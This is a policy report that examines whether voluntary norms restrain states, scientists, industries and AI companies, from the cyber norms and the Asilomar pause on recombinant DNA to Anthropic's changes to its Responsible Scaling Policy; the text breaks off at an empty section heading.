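The best-known intrusions into American infrastructure have so far caused no damage. In May 2023, Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies revealed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of infrastructure operators. American agencies later found that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, and concluded that they were preparing for sabotage in a future conflict, which specialists call pre-positioning.

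| | Who blamed whom, and how fast | Reply | Cost to the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power cuts | Ukraine blamed Russia for the first within a week; Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for both in 2020 | Denial | American charges against six officers and EU sanctions, both in 2020 |
| NotPetya | Ukraine blamed Russia within a week; Britain and the United States did so after almost eight months | Denial, and complaints of a "Russophobic" campaign | American sanctions in 2018; also covered by the charges and sanctions of 2020 |
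| Volt Typhoon | The United States and its allies blamed China on the day they revealed the intrusions, years after these began | Denial, and counter-accusations | Public blame and the loss of access to some networks |

The penalties on Russia were lighter than they look. None of the six officers has stood trial. Russia was already under heavier sanctions for annexing Crimea, so being named as a hacker did little further harm to its reputation. In January 2022, fifteen months after the American charges and before the full-scale invasion, Russian military hackers wiped the computers of Ukrainian government agencies.

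Volt Typhoon shows a weakness in the norm. Breaking into a network isn't the same as damaging it, so a literal reader could say that China has complied. Lewis suggests closing the gap with a new norm against pre-positioning, which means planting malicious software in another country's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. That would also limit what the United States could do. At the UN in February 2025, the American delegate condemned Chinese pre-positioning, and the Chinese delegate asked whether the United States could promise that it had never done the same. The New York Times had reported in 2019 that the United States had done so in Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied.

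China's national computer virus centre called Volt Typhoon an American "false flag", a claim that is almost certainly untrue, according to an analysis from RUSI. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting with American officials, who took the remarks as a warning over Taiwan. If so, exposing the intrusions did more to convey China's threat than to punish China.

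States have kept the norm on territory no better. Criminal gangs have worked from Russia for years, and in 2022 one of them crippled ministries in Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency. Russia arrested members of another gang in January 2022, after President Biden pressed President Putin about attacks on American companies, but cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a month later. Joe Devanny, a lecturer in war studies, finds in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (2025) that harbouring these criminals seems to have done little damage to Russia's reputation.

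Albania imposed one of the strongest diplomatic penalties so far. Less than two months after a cyberattack on its government services in July 2022, it blamed Iran, cut off diplomatic relations and expelled the embassy's staff. The United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry, but within days hackers struck Albania again. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) uses the case to argue that repeated public blame can gradually build a common practice of objecting to such behaviour. That may be true, but the penalties did not deter the accused state here.

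### Why it takes so long to blame someone

Investigators rarely find one decisive piece of evidence. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye describes how it accumulates clues, such as whose interests an intrusion serves, what hours the intruders work and what language their software uses. Hackers can fake such clues, as the Russian officers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics did when they left traces pointing to North Korea. But a disguise is hard to keep up for years, and a group that attacks many victims tends to reuse its tools and people.

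Christopher Porter, then FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, argued in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control Treaties* (2017) that attribution had proved less of an obstacle than many expected. He thought it was harder to determine an intrusion's purpose. If an energy company finds foreign software in its network, the intruders may be spying, preparing an attack, or both.

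Much of the remaining delay is political. Private researchers linked the first Ukrainian power cut to a Russian hacking group within weeks, while Britain waited four years to accuse Russia officially. By keeping quiet, a government avoids questions about what it intends to do and the possible need to reveal how it knows who was responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What's in a Norm?* argues that Russian actors very likely hacked the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, though their links to the Russian government are less certain. It urges British ministers to respond to press reports about the hack, if only to deny them.

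So a breach can go unpunished because nobody noticed it, because nobody could prove who did it, or because those who knew preferred not to say. An earlier section's model of rivals' trust combined the three in a single probability, but better detection would fix only the first.

### The agreement that seemed to work

The best evidence of restraint in cyberspace comes from a deal outside the UN. For years Chinese hackers had stolen trade secrets from American companies, and the head of the National Security Agency called the thefts "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published evidence tying years of thefts to a unit of the Chinese army. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation irresponsible, and Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying soon made it harder for the United States to complain.

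The American government then moved from complaints to penalties. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers, the first US charges against foreign officials for commercial hacking. In April 2015 President Obama issued an order allowing sanctions on hackers, and that summer newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. A week before President Xi's state visit, Obama warned publicly that the issue would put "significant strains" on relations unless the two countries resolved it.

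On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Ordinary spying remained acceptable. G20 leaders endorsed the same norm soon afterwards, and Britain, Germany and Canada made similar deals with China.

FireEye studied 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. (An intrusion that lasted several months is counted in each of them.) The Council on Foreign Relations' *US China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that an American assistant attorney general confirmed the decline.

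The fall began more than a year before the agreement, so this is a good case for using the baseline that Downs and colleagues recommend. Between April 2014 and July 2015, the number of active intrusions fell by about two a month. At that rate, about 20 would still have been active in May 2016. The actual number was at least 15 lower, which is a rough estimate of how much the agreement and the final threats added to the decline. The earlier decline may also have been partly due to American pressure, since it began around the time of the first criminal charges.

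Xi's reforms are another explanation. He was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, which would have reduced freelance theft whatever the Americans did. FireEye gave weight to these reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and called the agreement only one point among several changes.

The hackers may also have become better at hiding. Porter conceded that FireEye could have missed some of them, but doubted that theft could have continued on the old scale without any victim or security company noticing. FireEye's customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, though a critic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor thought the sample was too small to show a trend. Some groups had found other targets. Porter reported that Chinese operations against political and military targets in Asia increased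 as commercial theft in the United States declined.

Accounts of how long the restraint lasted differ. In June 2017 Porter still put the theft of American intellectual property close to zero, whereas Lewis writes that the agreement collapsed after a few months. They differ partly over which thefts count as violations. Porter treated the theft of technology with military uses as ordinary spying, and didn't count the theft of personal records or of business information useful in negotiations. Lewis reports that the Chinese government came to argue that stealing even purely commercial technology served national security by strengthening the country's technological base, a reading under which the agreement forbade almost nothing.

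In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers over thefts from companies in at least a dozen countries. The two governments were by then in a trade war, and since the United States had imposed tariffs anyway, China probably had less to lose by resuming the thefts.

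The agreement passes this report's test for restraint better than the UN norms do, because China seems to have given up profitable thefts for a year or two. Stigma played a part, since exposure embarrassed the Chinese government and helped American leaders confront it. But exposure alone had produced only denials in 2013, and the thefts declined after the United States began to threaten more concrete consequences.

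### Counting what states do

Nobody has a comparable count for the UN norms. Pawlak and Rupp's *A UN Effect?* (2026), the most detailed recent work, identifies 55 activities that put the norms into practice in the European Union, including laws, policies and institutions. The EU had done more about the positive duties, such as protecting infrastructure, than about the prohibitions. That is partly a problem of evidence, because a government can point to a cybersecurity law but can't easily show that it refrained from an attack.

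Pawlak and Rupp counted any measure whose content matched a norm, whether or not the norm was the reason for adopting it. This is a sensible way to map existing measures, but it can't show that the norms changed anything. European governments, for example, would have wanted to protect their power stations even without a UN norm.

Few states report publicly on how they implement the norms. Pawlak and Rupp name Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Britain as having published papers on this, though Russia's uses a different list of norms. Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers to UNIDIR's survey on implementation. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts 37 states with a published position on the related question of how international law applies to hacking.

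The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, issues a yearly "thermometer" on which a higher reading means less stability. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* reports another rise. The reading summarises the coalition's view of the year's events rather than counting violations, so it is only weak evidence that compliance is getting worse.

### Do the norms do anything?

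Devanny thinks the norms at best state the obvious, and that states break the prohibitions so routinely that they undermine confidence in the whole exercise. Cybercrime and pre-positioning have both grown worse since 2015. Devanny's explanation is that diplomats make the promises while soldiers and spies run the operations, and the two groups may hardly consult each other. In *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?* (2025), cybersecurity analyst Tom Uren doubts that the people who design operations care about norms at all.

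Defenders of the norms set a more modest standard. Louise Marie Hurel argues in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace* that the norms give states a common language for saying what they expect of each other. When France first publicly attributed a cyberattack to another state, it cited violations of the norms, and Czechia has done the same. If the attacker endorsed the norms, the victim doesn't have to begin by arguing about what the rules are. In 2011 Martha Finnemore, the political scientist cited earlier on the life cycle of norms, compared this approach to managing a chronic illness rather than curing it.

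Defenders of the norms can also point out that no state has used hacking in peacetime to black out a whole country or kill large numbers of people, although several could probably try. But states had reasons to avoid such attacks before the norms existed. The New York Times reported in 2009 that American officials had dropped a plan in 2003, twelve years before the norms, to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by hacking, because they feared that the damage would spread through the world's banks.

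Better evidence could show which of the two views is right. If the norms restrain states, emergency response teams should have become safer since 2015 relative to similar government offices that no norm protects. Accusations that cite a norm should attract more allies, or heavier penalties, than equally well-founded ones that don't. The most direct proof would be internal records showing that officials abandoned an operation they wanted because it would break a norm. If the sceptics are right, the records would show lawyers and diplomats raising the norms and commanders going ahead regardless. Most of these records are secret. On the available evidence, the sceptics are right that the main powers haven't changed their conduct much, but the norms have changed how victims accuse them, as the defenders argue.

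### From hacking to AI

Lopez Conte's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), published by UNIDIR, examines how the cyber norms might carry over to military AI. The parallels also extend to the civilian companies developing frontier AI.

Hacking and AI development both rely on tools with many innocent uses. Porter notes that governments tried to restrict exports of hacking software, but that many intruders now mostly use the same ordinary programs as system administrators. The 2015 agreement avoided this problem by forbidding theft for a particular purpose, commercial advantage, rather than forbidding a tool. Norms for AI likewise have to target practices rather than the technology itself. But China could claim that its purpose was national security, and an AI company could similarly describe unchecked automated research as safety research.

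Secrecy may be a greater problem for AI than for hacking. The victim of a hack has the evidence on its own computers and a motive to find it, and can hire a security company to help. FireEye could count Chinese intrusions because its customers were the targets. When a company trains a model recklessly, there is no victim until something goes wrong, and the company holds nearly all the evidence before then. Evaluators embedded in the company would be the closest equivalent to FireEye, but the company would have to let them in.

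Attribution should be easier for frontier AI in one respect. Few organisations can build a frontier model, so outsiders will usually know who made a model that causes harm. They are less likely to know what the developer did beforehand and who approved it, and in a race this close, even a few months' delay in finding out would matter.

Under the UN norms, a state must not "knowingly" shelter hackers, which gives it a reason not to look for them. Similarly, if AI companies promise never to release a model that they know to be dangerous, the promise rewards those that test the least. It would be safer to require the tests themselves, as the norm of publishing a system card begins to do.

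Finally, the states that wrote the cyber norms benefit from breaking them, and they left out espionage, which they valued most. AI companies that write their own norms have the same incentive. The White House accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. A company's policy staff, who negotiate such accords, may also have as little say over its next training run as diplomats have over their country's hackers.

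## Have scientists and industries restrained themselves before?

Diplomats negotiated the cyber norms for hackers they didn't control. When scientists or companies agree to limit their own work, the people making the promise are also the ones who must keep it, so these cases are more like that of AI developers.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg dropped the experiment. He restrained himself, since no rule forbade the experiment and he had wanted the result, but he may have been swayed more by the scientists' arguments than by fear of their disapproval.

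Two years later, many laboratories could combine DNA from different species. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that scientists at the 1973 Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids decided to make their worries public. In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter in Science and Nature asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The moratorium was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks.

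That conference met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, participants agreed that containment should be an essential part of designing an experiment and should match the estimated risk. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. Most experiments could then resume, ending the full moratorium after about seven months.

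Berg later said that everyone had observed the pause, and no breach is known. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publishing would have exposed anyone who broke the pause. The sacrifice was also small, since everyone expected the pause to end soon.

In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biomedical research, published guidelines along the lines the scientists had recommended. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that some critics worried about research without government funding, which the guidelines didn't bind.

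The funding rules mattered a lot in the race to make insulin in bacteria. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public found out only months later. A Harvard team took its human insulin experiment to a military laboratory in England because the American guidelines required the strictest containment. The team probably would not have gone there to satisfy a norm alone. The start-up Genentech beat both teams in 1978 with DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which faced lighter restrictions.

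In December 1978 the NIH relaxed its guidelines and, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes, suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By then scientists had done many experiments without an accident, and most thought the danger was smaller than they had feared.

*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar. The Soviet government broke that treaty on a huge scale, while the scientists' informal pause held. One likely reason for the difference is that Soviet weapons scientists had no need to publish.

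### Gene-edited babies

According to Gladstone Institutes' *Scientists Comment on Claim of Gene-Edited Babies*, scientists also agreed in 2015 to pause heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. The organisers of a summit in Washington that December said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had shown the method to be safe and society had broadly agreed to it. In 2017 a report from the American national academies made this limit less clear by concluding that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight.

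In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known beforehand. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. According to emails that the Associated Press obtained, Mello objected and asked not to hear more, but remained an adviser. Three Stanford academics had also known something of the plans. Stanford later cleared them of misconduct and found that they had told He they had serious concerns. None of these people alerted the public, and it wasn't obvious whom they should have told. In terms of the earlier model, the chance of detection stayed low even though respected insiders knew, because they treated the breach as a private matter.

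Once the news was out, more than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned the experiment as "crazy", and He's university dismissed him. In March 2019 a group of scientists called for an international moratorium, and that December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, according to Fortune. The offence was illegal medical practice, because China's criminal code did not yet mention edited embryos. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports that China later added a ban on implanting edited embryos.

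No other scientist is known to have produced a gene-edited baby since He Jiankui. It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from his disgrace and how much from his prison sentence. Some of the apparent agreement was also preference falsification. In an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a reporter describes scientists who privately think it is time to relax about editing embryos but are mostly too timid to say so, no doubt mindful of what happened to He.

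Since 2025, companies have said openly that they want to create gene-edited babies. The first to announce this publicly was a new company founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who told NPR (2025) about it that August. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) counts three start-ups with such ambitions in 2025. Tie's closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, but she immediately started another, Origin Genomics, which was testing its technology on cells in September, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that a second start-up, Preventive, had raised $30 million from investors including Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive. Preventive's executives had reportedly said in private that a couple was interested in taking part. Its founder denies working with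 any couple or preparing to implant an edited embryo, according to Particle News.

Academic scientists have also moved closer to breaking the norm. In mid-2026 a team at Columbia University reported using a more precise technique to edit human embryos, without starting any pregnancies. Alexis Komor, who helped invent that technique, thought the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, 2026). A year earlier, three professional societies had said that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler responded to the Columbia work with another call for a temporary moratorium (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026).

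The norm against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo has apparently held since 2018, but the taboo on planning one has gone. Law now provides much of the restraint. Every year Congress adds a provision to a spending bill to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 with penalties of up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Private licences add another restriction. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. But Undark reports that people in the industry have talked of going to countries with looser rules.

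The potential profits help explain the timing. According to an estimate cited by Undark, embryo editing could benefit fewer than a dozen American births a year, those in which the parents would otherwise pass a genetic disease to every embryo. The market would be much larger if parents could pay for taller or cleverer children, and some of the entrepreneurs openly say that this is their goal.

### Mirror life

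Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living cells use only one form of each. A mirror cell would use the opposite forms. Mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and crops, and the natural predators of bacteria might not recognise them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Some of them had wanted to build one. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that American, Chinese and European authorities had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but that no group is now known to be trying to create a mirror organism.

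Most biologists who support the norm against building mirror life gave up nothing for it, though Adamala and a few others gave up a scientific ambition. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the first mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away, and no existing product depends on one. The commercial interest is in mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists continue to make these molecules, although a UN advisory board warned in March 2026 that progress on them would make a whole organism cheaper and easier to build. The norm will be seriously tested if drug research ever makes a whole organism seem only a small step away.

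Still, scientists agreed on this norm before anyone had investors to satisfy. AI developers have mostly missed that opportunity.

### A code that attracted polluters

The chemical industry acted after its reputation had suffered. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the American trade association therefore launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt its principles and codes, which included more than a hundred management practices.

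Under the codes, companies had to reduce pollution, but not by any set amount. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that the plants had to report to the government. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business.

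Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies that didn't, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during the period, so the analysis with those controls had little chance of detecting a difference. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

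Total emissions in the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' progress sped up while members' did not. Without that comparison, an observer could have credited Responsible Care with the members' progress. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it.

Their main explanation is that membership appealed more to dirty companies than to clean ones. Suppose that membership costs $2 million a year in paperwork. A clean company that people already trust might gain only $1 million from joining, while a dirty one that fears lawsuits might gain $3 million, so only the dirty one joins. If auditors would make it spend another $5 million on cleaning up, it would stay out, and membership would become a more reliable sign of a clean company. Without auditors, a shared code can also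 hide differences that outsiders would otherwise notice, because every member can point to the same promises. Some companies did join for better reasons. Large and well-known companies joined more often, probably because the industry's bad reputation hurt them more.

By 2002 the association had a new management system and a security programme that outsiders had to verify, the Duke Chronicle (2002) reported. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on this research, argues that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and usually on independent checks.

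### Nuclear plants as each other's hostages

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced plant staff to inspect one another's plants. If a team finds a serious gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also monitors plants between visits, and managers can compare their plant with the rest of the industry.

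INPO doesn't publish its plant grades, but it has shown them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues who all knew. This is a reputational sanction from peers who know the industry well. Keeping the grades private also lets staff admit mistakes to the inspectors without giving evidence to the press.

The executives had good reason to care about one another's plants, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the official regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively mandatory.

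The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the official regulator, can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the Commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much that power mattered. INPO had criticised its management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The top executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO was also pressing the company's board.

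Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the end of the 1990s. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to peer review.

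### Which of these do AI companies resemble?

| | Community | Profit from a breach | Visibility of a breach | Law or money behind the norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small and academic | Low at first | High, through publication | Public funders, soon afterwards | Held |
| Heritable gene editing | Worldwide, now with start-ups | Possibly large | Low before a birth | Bans in many countries | One known breach, now weakening |
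| Mirror life | A few laboratories | Almost none | Fairly high | Funders could refuse grants | Held, but barely tested |
| Responsible Care | About 180 companies | Moderate | Low, except for reported emissions | Expulsion, never used | No measurable benefit |
| INPO | 27 members today | Low, with a large shared risk | High to inspectors | Regulator and insurers | Apparently strong |

Norms can fail even in a small community. Few people knew about He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment, and they knew one another, yet it went ahead. The norms held best where people had little to gain by breaking them, or where someone could inspect what others were doing and appeal to a powerful body.

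There are even fewer leading AI companies than nuclear utilities, and a disaster at one would damage the rest. But most American utilities in INPO's early years had a regional monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching a neighbour to run a safer plant. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They would probably not let a rival's engineers inspect their training runs, so embedded evaluators would have to come from outside the industry. No law makes AI companies pay for one another's accidents, either.

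In other respects, AI developers look more like the chemical companies. Their frameworks often describe procedures rather than results, and the public tends to blame "AI" rather than a particular developer. Selection may be less of a problem than it was for Responsible Care, because nearly all the leading American developers have published a framework. But if careful and careless developers make similar promises, those promises won't help customers or recruits tell them apart.

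AI companies also don't need to publish, as biologists do, because they can profit from a reckless shortcut by selling the finished model. Employees who know about the shortcut are in much the same position as the scientists who knew about the twins, with the added risk of losing their jobs if they speak.

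## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's code because American law required plants to report their emissions. Nobody collects comparable figures on AI safety, so checking whether AI companies keep their promises has to start with what the companies publish about themselves.

### Sixteen companies at the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have both staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect unreleased model weights, to reward people who report flaws, and to publish their models' capabilities and limitations. The government set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

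In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

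Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their voluntary safety promises and found an average of 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored lowest with 13. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven of the companies scored zero in that area.

Some of the points were easy to earn. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list.

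The scores may still understate what the companies did, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, and describing security in detail may help thieves. Several of the eleven companies with no points for security also develop few models of their own. In other ways the scores are generous. A company got credit for a helpful step even if it also took another that worked against the first, and the study couldn't show whether the company would have taken the helpful step anyway.

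The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. The extra two months hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes safety guidance. But all six had also signed in July, so the study can't separate the effect of the Forum from that of signing early. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored 37 per cent. It had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

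This is the reverse of Responsible Care, which attracted the more polluting chemical companies. But it isn't much more encouraging, because companies that promise to do what they already do give up very little.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a frontier safety framework before the February 2025 summit in Paris, setting thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

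Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic had published frameworks by the end of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 followed in the days around the summit, which suggests the deadline influenced them. xAI published only a draft, which applied to future models, and promised a final version within three months. The final version took six months, and in the meantime the company released Grok 4 without a safety report.

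By December 2025, METR's count had reached twelve of the twenty signatories. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among those missing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) gave the same total.

The frameworks usually name abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, most often in biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Many also describe when the company would hold back a model. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such documents, so publishing them is no longer purely voluntary. What the documents say is still hard to test. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

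### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a promise not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

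The policy did lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. To meet ASL-3, the company built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the policy prompted it to develop these safeguards. This is the company's own account, but it fits the test for restraint fairly well, since stronger safeguards take staff time and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic also says the burden was reasonable.

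Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened the policy in small ways. In October 2024, it admitted that it had fallen short of its own rules in four respects. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and one set of tests wasn't designed to establish the required safety margin. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with an informal estimate. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state.

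Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. Rushing tests can make them worse, and few companies would have admitted to being three days late. Even so, the changes match the prediction of Jindani and Young's model that a norm will dilute through steps too small to provoke much of a reaction.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to stop. It gave three main reasons:

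- Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- The safeguards for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

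All three rested on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections in the first group but moved stronger security against theft by well-resourced states into the second.

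Critics called this a broken promise. Anthropic had let people believe that the commitment was binding, and recruits and supporters may have relied on it. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, added that the old promise raised the reputational stakes. If Anthropic had released a model without adequate safeguards, it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They argued that the company wouldn't face the same reaction now if it reported that the risks were too high but released the model anyway. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The retreat from safety pledges that Axios described five months later is consistent with that worry, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's decision was the cause.

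Defenders of version 3.0 say it is more honest. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think it better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very expensive pause.

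The new duties are easier to check in some respects. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only internally, and it keeps a public list of dated safety goals. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic had set this goal with only "moderate confidence" and a deadline of January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, and its policy states that such goals are not hard commitments.

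Both sides have a point, because the new policy makes it easier to check whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but it also promises less. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so the promise to stop was never tested in the situation it was meant for.

### From 3.0 to 3.4

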